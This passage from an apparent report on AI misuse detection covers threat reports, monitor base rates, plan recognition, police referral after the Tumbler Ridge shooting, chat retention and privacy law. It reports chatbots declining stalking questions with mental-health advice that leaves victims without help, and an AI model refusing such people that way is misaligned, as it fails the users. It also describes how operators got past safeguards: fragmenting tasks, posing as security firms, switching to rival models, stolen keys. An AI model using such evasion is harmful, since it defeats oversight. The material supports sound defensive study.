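Companies that run assistants use more than one means of detection. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information as sources of leads. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an approach based on patterns of behaviour instead of isolated interactions with a model.

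The espionage campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) shows why patterns across tasks matter. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms, and no single task revealed the campaign. Their sustained activity, which peaked at several operations per second, eventually led to detection in mid-September 2025. Investigators then spent ten days mapping the campaign and banning accounts as they found them. By then, the group had targeted about 30 organizations and broken into a handful. Anthropic gave no start date, so the delay before detection is unknown.

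Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Nine were influence operations, which try to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them. Anthropic credits outside tips for two of the nine, its internal detections for two, and its own investigations for the other five. The table gives examples from both reports.

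| Campaign | What led Anthropic to it | How far it had gone |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage against about 30 organizations | Sustained activity | A handful of successful intrusions |
| Pro-Russian content for a radio station in the Central African Republic | A tip from outside investigators | Daily broadcasts |
| Political posts in Kenya | A tip from OpenAI | Posts that reached almost nobody |
| About 70 fake news sites | An investigation of influence operations in the region | At least 8,913 articles, with few readers |
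| Guidance software for rockets | An investigation of suspected weapons work | A test firing, which apparently failed |
| A service giving virus researchers in unsupported countries access to Claude | One blocked request | Dozens of researchers served |

Anthropic caught some of these projects late. The rocket builders had divided their work so that no session showed the whole purpose, and they could still use Claude within hours of the test firing to work out what had gone wrong. A consultant in Mali had finished enough of a national surveillance system for the customer to run it on its own computers, so banning the consultant's account didn't stop it. In the fake news case, at least eleven weeks passed between the coordinated articles that Anthropic cites as a warning sign and the ban. But Anthropic caught another surveillance project, aimed at social media users in Iran and the Gulf, while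 it was still a pilot.

Conversation content sometimes provided the first clue. In the virus research case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application, and the investigation that followed uncovered the whole service. Anthropic doesn't claim that these scientists intended harm. More often in the reports, investigators used content to learn who was involved and what they were doing. Iranian operators who hid their location kept mentioning their institutions and jobs in their chats. A man producing fake news in Bangladesh wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". A Russian procurement manager's requests for quotes and suppliers each looked mundane, but he also had Claude write briefings for his director that described the work as a way around European trade controls.

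OpenAI found similar documents. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit status reports that described a wider set of covert operations. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another group that also used ChatGPT to edit its work reports, which revealed how it thought about its own security. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) adds that these accounts wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location.

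People who conceal a plan from an assistant still have to explain it to their bosses. One progress report can reveal more about the plan than fifty requests for components, because it contains what plan recognition tries to infer: the goal, the steps taken and often the steps remaining. This supports Azarafrooz's advice to read the prompts, since a monitor that keeps only an inventory would discard such a report.

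A company in China used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps, with about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, and the deception was not visible in any single exchange. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian group building malicious software, but Anthropic says its safeguards were less consistent when the work came in fragments over later, smaller sessions.

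These reports don't contain enough detail to work out what share of the evidence came from conversations. Anthropic often says only that it found an operation through "internal investigations", which could have started from a transcript, a payment record or a connection to a known account. The reports also cover only the cases Anthropic chose as the most notable and novel it had found, and they omit campaigns that nobody found. Even the larger set of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which it identified through automated safeguards and investigations, can't show what share of misuse escaped detection.

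### Several accounts and several providers

All the monitors tested above treat each account as a separate person, but the Bangladeshi fake news operation used 29 accounts. Linking accounts requires other evidence that they belong together, and Isak and Dressman suggest payment details, device fingerprints, login tokens and internet addresses. Anthropic already uses account metadata in this way against networks of fraudulent accounts, and tries to trace the accounts to an organization instead of banning them one at a time.

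Linking accounts often brings in a lot of innocent material. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers who were writing software for armed drones, and eight of the nine contained only ordinary freelance work.

The opposite problem occurs when many people use one account. One account in the September report was a relay that resold access to more than a dozen unrelated customers. If three of them each obtained a different document for opening a café, the merged inventory would show three of five components, although nobody had more than one. Stolen access keys cause a worse version of this problem, because the thief's requests appear under the key owner's name. One political hacking campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys, so an account-level inventory would have attributed its requests to the keys' owners.

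Users also spread projects across companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is rarely limited to one platform and that some groups use different AI models at different stages. The dating app company gave separate jobs to models from several providers. The service for virus researchers used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. It reached Claude partly through an arrangement under which Anthropic kept no record of the content, and its operator returned within days of the ban.

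Providers help each other. For example, a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan account. But they mostly describe sharing tips, account details and technical indicators, which help another company find the same people. They don't describe merging records of what each user has obtained. If a user gets two components from one provider and three from another, neither provider's inventory will include more than three of the five.

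## Error rates, base rates and what to do with a suspicion

When very few users are malicious, even a good monitor is wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose one user in 10,000 is malicious, and a monitor has a recall of 75% and a false positive rate of 1%. Among a million users, it flags 75 of the 100 malicious ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 75 of its 10,074 flags are right, so its precision is 0.7%.

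If $b$ is the base rate (the share of users who really are malicious), $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

This is Bayes' rule with the flag as the evidence. Better recall hardly helps, because a monitor that caught all 100 malicious users would still have a precision of only 1%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% raises precision to 43%.

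Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for programs that watch computer systems for break-ins, and that the rate they need may be too low to achieve. People tend to ignore the base rate when they judge evidence intuitively. Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

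The base rate of one in 10,000 used here is an assumption. A company can't measure its true base rate directly, because it doesn't know about the malicious users it missed. The table gives the precision of a monitor with 75% recall at several base rates.

| Share of users who are malicious | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 0.1% | False positive rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
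| 1 in 1,000 | 7% | 43% | 88% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.7% | 7% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.07% | 0.7% | 7% |

The top row shows the results when half of the test cases are malicious. All three monitors look nearly perfect there, although one produces a hundred times as many false alarms as another. Isak and Dressman's inventory detector, for example, had a precision of 95.5% on an evenly split test, which implies a false positive rate of about 3.6%. If one user in 10,000 were malicious, the same error rates would give a precision of 0.2%.

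OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) that it has 1.2 billion weekly users. If one in 10,000 is malicious and the first monitor checks everyone once a week, it catches 90,000 malicious users and wrongly flags 12 million harmless ones. At ten minutes per case, reading all the flags would take about 50,000 full-time reviewers. If the false positive rate were 0.01%, the monitor would wrongly flag 120,000 people a week, and reading all the flags would take fewer than 900 reviewers.

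Running a second monitor on the flagged cases can raise precision if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first monitor's, precision rises from 0.7% to 36%, while recall falls to 56%. If both monitors flag a crime novelist's research for the same reason, the second adds nothing.

### Ranking explanations by their cost

Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka call their method of ranking explanations by expected harm utility-based plan recognition. It multiplies the probability of each explanation $h$ by $C(h)$, the cost to the observer if that explanation is true:

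$$\text{expected cost}(h) = P(h \mid O) \times C(h)$$

The system raises an alarm when the highest expected cost reaches a threshold. In their example, a camera is watching a passenger in an airport and can't tell whether she is carrying a suitcase. She stops and bends down. She may be putting a suitcase down or picking one up, and the system works out which possibility deserves attention:

1. Before she bends, there is a 50% chance that she has a suitcase.
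2. Someone who has stopped with a suitcase puts it down with probability 0.2, and someone who has stopped without one picks one up with probability 0.3.
3. The two explanations therefore have weights of $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.10$ and $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$. Scaled to add up to one, these become 40% for putting down and 60% for picking up.
4. An abandoned suitcase has a cost of 10 and a collected one has a cost of 0, so the expected costs are 4 and 0.

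Putting down now ranks first, although picking up is more probable. An earlier program for simulated air combat assumed the worst explanation that fitted, however unlikely. This method is more careful because it multiplies by the probability, which lets the observer ignore a disaster that is improbable enough.

Costs can also accumulate. In another test, a simulated driver changes lanes repeatedly, and each change has a cost of 10. One or two changes mean little, but a long series crosses the threshold. A threshold of 50 caught all 100 dangerous drivers and wrongly flagged 1% of 100 safe ones. (This was another half-malicious test. If one driver in 10,000 drove like that, about 1% of the flags would be right.)

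The method finds rare dangers by accepting more false accusations. In the home alarm example, someone who asked when houses usually stand empty had a 3.9% chance of being a burglar. If 100,000 people ask this, about 3,900 are burglars and 96,100 are homeowners. A system that uses probability alone flags none of them. Suppose instead that burglary has a harm score of 100, protecting a house has a score of 0, and the system flags anyone whose expected harm is at least 3. The expected harm for each person is 3.9, so the system flags all 100,000. It catches every burglar but also accuses 96,100 homeowners on the same evidence. More serious harms lead to more false accusations because a lower probability is enough for a flag. With a harm score of a million, a probability of three in a million is enough.

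The example goes wrong because it counts only what a missed burglar costs. An operator also has to count what its response does to an innocent person. Let $A$ be that harm, let $B$ be the harm that the response prevents when the suspicion is right, and let $p$ be the probability that it is right. Responding is worthwhile if $pB > (1-p)A$, which means

$$p > \frac{A}{A+B}$$

If a response prevents 99 times as much harm as it does to an innocent person, a chance of just over 1% that the user is planning harm justifies it. If the two harms are equal, the chance has to be above 50%. An operator therefore needs a low threshold for asking a question and, for the same danger, a much higher one for closing an account.

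### Who gets wrongly flagged

False alarms fall mostly on people whose honest work looks like part of a harmful plan: security staff who test their own networks, clinicians who ask about overdoses, novelists who need a convincing burglary, and researchers who study weapons or extremism. An overall false positive rate can hide this. If security staff make up 1% of users, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of them and nobody else has an overall rate of just 0.01%. It would also tend to flag the same people repeatedly.

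Measurements of how error rates differ between groups of users are hard to find, and the nearest evidence compares kinds of conversation. One of the cyber misuse probes described earlier flagged about ten times as many harmless sessions in one collection as in another, and He and colleagues found that their probe did worse on professional conversations full of specialist terms. Both results suggest that experts are most at risk of being wrongly flagged, but neither gives a rate for any profession. Researchers could measure this fairly easily by collecting real work conversations from nurses, novelists and penetration testers and reporting a separate rate for each group.

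Victims are a particularly difficult case because they need to know what the person harming them might do. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots answer questions about partners who use technology to spy on, harass or control someone. The researchers tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now superseded, and two chatbots built for abuse survivors, Ruth and Aimee. They took 193 questions from research papers, Reddit and Quora, and judged 54 of them "potentially adversarial", including a request for spyware that works on a recent iPhone.

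The overlap is easy to see in the other 139. One is about how an ex who owns the family's phone plan can see details of calls and texts. A victim needs the answer to protect herself, but the plan's owner could use it to spy on her. Similarly, Prakash and colleagues point out that stalking apps and parental control apps can do similar things and differ mainly in intent, consent, legitimacy and who holds power over whom. The models often treated parental control software as legitimate in itself and recommended it.

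All four chatbots could help abusers. Ruth and Aimee answered two thirds of the adversarial questions, but that share may rest on very few cases, because the experts closely rated only 49 answers from each chatbot, six of them to adversarial questions. The general-purpose models had been told that every question came from a victim. This makes the result a poor measure of how well a model detects stalkers, but it reflects an assistant's real situation, since an assistant can't check whether a user who claims to be a victim is one.

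Refusing more often would protect some victims and harm others, who already get poor help. Experts found that 60% of responses left out critical safety warnings, for example that an abuser may become more dangerous when a victim changes her accounts or devices. Survivors who rated the advice raised the same fear 72 times. One said that getting her own phone plan could lead to an argument about why she wanted it. A police visit or a suspension notice that her partner sees could do the same. Abusers also often share or control a victim's accounts, so an account-level monitor may combine both people's requests into one suspicious history.

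Sometimes the person with the harmful plan is not the user. *Same violence, different answer* (2026), a study of how AI assistants respond to coercive control in different languages, describes a woman whose partner wants to see her location at all times. She asks an assistant to write him a letter that apologizes for refusing, admits fault and promises to keep her location on. A monitor that looks for harmful users will find nothing wrong, because the woman isn't planning any harm. To recognize the danger, it would have to infer her partner's plan from her request.

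### From a question to a suspension

The table applies the rule $p > A/(A+B)$ to the main responses, in rough order of severity. The values in the middle column are judgments, because the published rules use words like "credible" rather than probabilities.

| Response | How sure the operator must be about the user | What a wrongly suspected user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | Barely suspicious | Answer it |
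| Partial answer | Not at all, if the missing details would be dangerous in anyone's hands | Ask for something safer |
| Refusal | Slightly, for a grave harm; fairly, for a minor one | Explain, or look elsewhere |
| Closer monitoring | Slightly | Usually nothing, if they don't know about it |
| Human review | Enough to justify a stranger reading the conversation | Rely on the reviewer to notice the mistake |
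| Suspension | Nearly certain of a serious violation | Appeal |
| Police report | Convinced that there is a credible danger to someone | Explain to the police |

A clarifying question takes an honest user a few seconds to answer and often leads to a better response. But a good explanation can't clear a user, because dishonest users can give one too. Suppose that 99% of homeowners and 90% of burglars give an innocent reason for asking when houses stand empty. An innocent reason then lowers the probability that the user is a burglar only from 3.9% to 3.5%, while any other answer, which a careless burglar might give, raises it to 29%. An assistant therefore gains little safety from asking if it treats a good explanation as proof of innocence, and it wastes honest users' time if it ignores all explanations.

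A partial answer avoids most of the guessing about intent. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company allows neutral questions about violence for factual, historical, educational or preventive reasons, but may leave out detailed instructions. This works well when the honest user doesn't need those details, such as a novelist writing a convincing poisoning scene. It doesn't work for a toxicologist who needs to know the dose to treat a patient.

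Stalking is a good test of where to draw this line. The news site Futurism gave five chatbots the same prompts about stalking. Grok described specific patterns of behaviour and recommended spyware apps. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI declined and encouraged the user to seek mental healthcare. Futurism thought Grok's answer would help a stalker more than a victim, which seems right. But advice to seek mental healthcare is meant for a stalker, so a victim would get nothing useful from it. An answer about recognizing surveillance, saving evidence and finding support would help a victim and be of little use to a stalker.

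When an assistant decides whether to refuse, the severity of the possible harm matters as much as its probability. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and to choose the response that would be best across all of them. Some tasks are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, while others are acceptable even if most senders mean harm, because the answer would help them do little. This weighing is close to utility-based plan recognition, except that it also counts what honest senders lose when Claude refuses. The constitution also warns against assuming bad intent on thin evidence.

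When an assistant refuses a request because one sender in a million might be dangerous, it hasn't judged that user to be dangerous, so a monitor shouldn't later count the refusal as evidence against them.

An assistant can also respond to a suspicion by monitoring more closely, which the user is less likely to notice. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier signs of danger so that ChatGPT can consider them in later conversations. The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. In tests on difficult cases spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm.

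Those tests used simulated high-risk conversations, so they don't measure how often a summary leads ChatGPT to treat a harmless user as a threat. In everyday chats, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without summaries. That is reassuring for most people, but everyday chats contain few of the cases where a false alarm is likely. A better test would use chats with crime writers and people who describe violence they have suffered. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is more worrying because an error in a summary can affect several later conversations. OpenAI describes no way for users to read or correct a summary.

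In OpenAI's process, automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff then read it in context, including any pattern of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or send the case to a more detailed investigation. A reviewer can notice, for example, that a user asking about poisons is writing a novel. But at a precision of 0.7%, a reviewer reads about 133 harmless cases for every malicious one, and reviewers who correctly dismiss that many flags will probably start to dismiss them too quickly. The automated flags therefore have to be accurate enough for human review to work.

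If the reviewers find a serious enough violation, OpenAI aims to suspend the user immediately, ban their other accounts and stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal. The company doesn't say how many do or how many succeed, although the success rate would be a useful clue to how often it bans the wrong person. (It would be only a clue, since some innocent people never appeal and some guilty ones are persuasive.)

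Suspension also has a drawback when the suspicion is right. The company can no longer see what the person is planning, and the person can go to another provider or try to open a new account.

### When a company tells the police

OpenAI says it notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. In rare cases where a teenager may be in acute distress, the company may also notify parents who have linked accounts, sharing only what they need to keep the teenager safe.

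A shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, showed how hard this decision is. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and then herself (DW, 2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's account in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had detected the ChatGPT account, and human reviewers had considered both banning it and referring it to the police. They banned it but didn't refer it, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper citing The Wall Street Journal, about a dozen employees debated whether to act. Some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to a post by Edelson, a law firm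 critical of OpenAI (*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*). Canadian police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack (Vancouver Sun, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026).

Detection and referral to human reviewers both worked. The disagreement was about the threshold. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so it probably wasn't imminent in June. Any imminence test has this problem, because plan recognition is most valuable early, while there is still time to intervene, and a plan is almost never imminent at that point.

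The ban didn't keep her off ChatGPT either. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI found a second account only after the attacker's name became public, even though it had a system for detecting banned users who return.

OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police in the months before the letter. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to consider the case a risk. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account if it found it today. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologized to the town for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported.

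OpenAI's decision not to call the police looks wrong in hindsight, but to judge its policy fairly, we also need to know how many other accounts looked just as alarming and led to nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2,000 accounts look this alarming and one belongs to a future attacker. Referring them all would send the police to 1,999 people who weren't going to attack anyone. If the police were certain to stop the attacker, this would be worthwhile as long as preventing the attack matters more than sparing those people a visit, and most people would probably say that it does. If the police would stop only one such attacker in ten, preventing one attack would have to matter more than sparing about 20,000 people a visit.

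Police visits themselves do harm. Edelson relays OpenAI's argument that referring users too often could distress a young person if officers turned up unannounced. Unlike an account ban, which can be reversed on appeal, a police visit can't be undone, and the person may have to explain it to family, neighbours or an employer. People who have violent thoughts but no intention of acting on them might also stop talking about them, which would leave both the assistant and the police with less warning.

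In the letter, O'Leary promises to work with Canada on transparency about OpenAI's reports to the police. The most useful figures would be how many accounts the company refers under the looser criteria and how often the police then find a real danger.

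## What keeping and linking conversations costs in privacy

A wrong accusation harms the person accused. Linked monitoring also costs everyone else something, because a company has to keep and join the conversations of all its users to find the few who have a harmful plan. That cost has four parts:

- Storage: the longer a company keeps a conversation, the more chances someone has to steal it, demand it in court or buy it.
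- Joining: the company puts together conversations that the user kept apart.
- Inference: the company works out things the user never said, such as an illness, a political view or a plan.
- Disclosure: a reviewer, a court or the police read the result.

Suppose a woman asks an assistant about the side effects of lithium. In a second conversation she asks how courts decide custody, and in a third how to open a bank account her husband can't see. Anyone who reads all three conversations will guess that she has bipolar disorder and is about to leave her husband, though she has told the assistant neither.

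A plan recognizer can't work without joining and inference. It has to join the burglar's four questions to detect the plan behind them, and its purpose is to infer a goal that the user hasn't stated. The calculation that raised the probability of burglary from 1% to 72% works just as well for pregnancy, debt or divorce. Storage and disclosure are easier to limit, since a company can keep something smaller than the text and nobody has to read most of the results.

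Developers can also easily add new things for the system to infer. Isak and Dressman suggest that their capability inventory could track a user's state of mind instead, to catch a delusion or crisis that builds over weeks or months. This might save lives, but it would turn a list of weapon parts into a running mental health record.

### How long companies keep conversations

The table gives the rules for ordinary users, taken from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's privacy page for Gemini apps (2026).

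| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chats | Until the user deletes them | No fixed limit, but the user can delete them | 18 months, unless the user picks 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Deleted chats | Erased within 30 days, with exceptions for security and law | Erased within 30 days, with similar exceptions | Copies that outside reviewers have seen stay for up to 3 years, unlinked from the account |
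| Chats that raise a safety concern | Longer if security requires it, with no stated limit | Text up to 2 years, safety scores up to 7 years | Up to 3 years if a person reviews them |

Anthropic may keep de-identified copies of chats for up to five years if the user allows training on them. Temporary chats don't appear in the user's history, but OpenAI may keep them for up to 30 days for safety, and Google keeps them for 72 hours.

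Anthropic can keep safety scores for five years longer than the text they were based on. If a classifier wrongly flags a nurse's question about overdoses and she later deletes the chat, Anthropic may still have the score but not the conversation that would show it was a mistake.

People can read some of these chats. Google uses human reviewers, including outside contractors, and disconnects chats from the user's account before contractors see them. Turning off the setting that saves activity stops reviews meant to improve Google's products, but not reviews for safety. A proposed class action alleges that OpenAI let outside companies review millions of ChatGPT conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

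Businesses can get a zero data retention contract, under which the provider doesn't store prompts or replies once it has answered. Without one, OpenAI keeps this content in its abuse logs for up to 30 days. Even under the contract, OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, and some features, such as stored files, need storage to work. OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models, with written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep and read whatever its classifiers flag.

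Anthropic's *API and data retention* has a similar exception that lets the company keep flagged content for up to two years, regardless of the contract. Since June 2026, Anthropic has also required 30 days of retention for its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that nobody at the company can read this data by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open it in cases such as an automated flag, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a temporary exemption from the 30-day rule for some business customers.

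### What European law says about profiling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, interests, reliability or behaviour. Scoring how likely a user is to be planning harm fits this definition.

The GDPR permits profiling but gives people rights against it. Google, for example, relies on "legitimate interests", a legal ground that doesn't require consent, to detect abuse and review suspicious activity. A user can object to processing on this ground, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons that override the user's interests. Preventing an attack is probably a compelling enough reason, but it is less clear whether the company could justify linking years of someone's harmless chats.

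Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorized by law. When a company relies on consent or a contract, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Refusing to answer one question is probably too minor to count, but closing an account that someone needs for work might count.

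Adding a human reviewer doesn't necessarily take a system outside Article 22. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores for lenders. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a suspicion score might be the real decision if reviewers almost always follow it. (In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, including to Article 22.)

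Information about health, politics, religion and sexuality gets extra protection. The court held in 2022 that this applies even when the information reveals such things only indirectly, so a guess about the woman's illness would probably count as health data even though she never mentioned a diagnosis.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. A monitor that works from a user's requests has evidence beyond those traits, but giving weight to the user's age or temperament would bring it closer to what the Act prohibits.

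### When a court overrides the retention period

A company can keep a promise to delete conversations only if no court orders it to preserve them. In 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations indefinitely, including ones that users had deleted, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered most ChatGPT plans and ordinary developer accounts, but not customers with zero retention or ChatGPT's enterprise and education plans. The order ended on 26 September 2025, but in October OpenAI reported that it still held some data from April to September.

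Later orders made OpenAI hand over conversations. The publishers wanted 120 million chats, and OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI then fought the order to produce that sample, whose chats date from between December 2022 and November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

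Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that the magistrate judge had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the chats. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* confirms that the company complied. In March, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs of ChatGPT's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

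The 20 million chats were a random sample, so the users who wrote them were not singled out for anything they had done. OpenAI holds tens of billions of such logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). A company could face the same kind of demand for any archive it keeps for safety.

Another risk is that a company will sell the conversations it has kept. Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale* reports that in October 2026, state attorneys general asked a bankruptcy judge to address privacy and the protection of minors before the company behind Character.AI, an AI entertainment platform, could sell its data.

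Businesses also face pressure to keep more records. On 3 December 2026, the US attorney general told prosecutors to consider whether a company's records reliably show what people told its AI to do and what the AI did. According to Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI*, the memo has prosecutors ask whether a company can justify zero data retention, but it creates no new legal duty.

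### Keeping less

A capability inventory lets a company discard the text after one reading. It doesn't include the woman's illness or marriage unless somebody adds them. But the label that remains is damaging. A chemistry student's inventory may show only that she has three of the five components of a bomb, without the evidence in her transcript that she was doing coursework. If the inventory leaked, it could hurt her more than the transcript would, and she would have no text to help her explain it.

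Isak and Dressman's inventory never forgets a component, which makes it robust to noise and bad for privacy for the same reason.

Expiry dates protect privacy and reduce false flags. But with a 30-day limit, a monitor would never see more than one or two steps at once of a project that advances once a month.

A small buffer stores less than a full log, but it keeps the messages that look worst. If a user is writing a crime novel, Azarafrooz's 50-item buffer might hold the 50 most alarming lines without the chapters around them.

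Aggregate analysis avoids looking at individuals at all. Tamkin and colleagues (2024) described Anthropic's system for this in *Clio*:

1. A language model summarizes each conversation, leaving out identifying details.
2. A program groups similar summaries.
3. It discards groups that contain too few users or conversations.
4. A model writes a description of each remaining group and checks it for private information.

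Clio lets analysts see that many people are asking for help with, say, tax forms, without seeing who they are. It helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. Clio discards small groups to protect individuals, but this also hides a lone person with an unusual plan. To ban the spammers, someone still has to trace the group back to its accounts.

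Another option is to do the checking on the user's own device. In 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos with a list of known child abuse images before uploading them. Apple would be able to read the results only after about 30 matches, and a person would then review them. Cryptography enforced this threshold through secret sharing, which hides a key $s$ in a polynomial:

$$f(x) = s + a_1 x + \ldots + a_{t-1} x^{t-1}$$

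Each match gives the company one point on the polynomial $f$. With $t$ points it can work out $f$ and compute the key, $s = f(0)$, but with fewer it learns nothing about the key. Apple abandoned the plan in 2022, after critics warned that governments could demand additions to the list.

A capability inventory could in principle use the same method, with each new component supplying a point. The method would protect only the accumulated record, because the most capable assistants run on the provider's computers, which have to receive the text anyway. A user who controls the device could also interfere with the check.

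Ordinary access rules also set a threshold by letting staff read only what a monitor has flagged. The privacy this gives depends on the monitor's precision, because each false flag lets staff read a harmless person's conversations.

### Letting the customer hold the data

OpenAI and Anthropic have both designed systems that link a business customer's conversations without the companies' staff reading them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which keeps the text on the customer's computers, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert.

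In Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the customer can likewise store the data in its own cloud account. Automated systems analyze a rolling window of traffic and send flags directly to the customer, whose staff investigate them.

These designs do more to change who sees flagged conversations than to keep them private. An employee's flagged conversations may now go to the employer, whom the employee might trust less than a stranger at an AI company. Having the customer investigate works well against a thief using stolen login details, but poorly if the people running the business have the harmful plan. With OpenAI's alert, someone outside the business at least learns that there may be a problem.

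Appeals are awkward as well. If OpenAI can't see the text, a customer that wants to contest an alert may have to hand it over, so the wrongly flagged customer gives up the privacy that the system was meant to protect. Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by an OpenAI engineer, lists appeals among the open problems, along with incidents and software updates. (An update matters because it can change what the automated system looks for.)

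Neither design is available to ordinary users, so someone planning to leave a violent husband has only the consumer settings. Anthropic developed its system with more than 100 businesses, including the largest US banks.

### Whether people ask less when someone is watching

The best-known evidence that surveillance discourages people from seeking information comes from studies of online behavior after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the US government was monitoring. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Penney found that views of 48 Wikipedia articles related to terrorism fell immediately after the revelations, and that the longer-term trend changed too. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2014), Marthews and Tucker examined Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries. People searched less for terms they thought might get them into trouble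 with the US government. Outside the United States, they also searched less for personally sensitive terms.

Neither study involved chatbots or a company's own safety checks, and both followed an unusually large news story, which probably had more effect than a line in a privacy policy would. But people tell chatbots things they would never type into an encyclopedia, so they have more to hold back. In *It's Only a Computer* (Lucas, Gratch and colleagues, 2014), people talked about themselves to a virtual interviewer. Those who believed a computer was running it were less afraid to open up than those who believed a person was. This suggests that the prospect of human review may discourage chatbot users more than automated checks do.

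Court cases could have a similar effect. *Your AI chats could be used in court* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that The Washington Post found 12 legal cases that had used chat histories.

A chilling effect would also distort the monitor's evidence. In the home alarm example, someone who asked when houses usually stand empty had a 3.9% chance of being a burglar. If half of the homeowners who would have asked become too nervous to, but the burglars still ask, that chance nearly doubles to 7.5%, even though the number of burglars hasn't changed.

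### Lawful secrets and grave harms

Hiding a goal is often legitimate. A woman leaving an abusive partner has to hide her plans, and so does a journalist protecting a source or a company preparing a takeover. For this reason, some planning researchers treat concealment as a form of privacy protection. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of a commander concealing troop movements and a crime writer who mustn't give away the ending.

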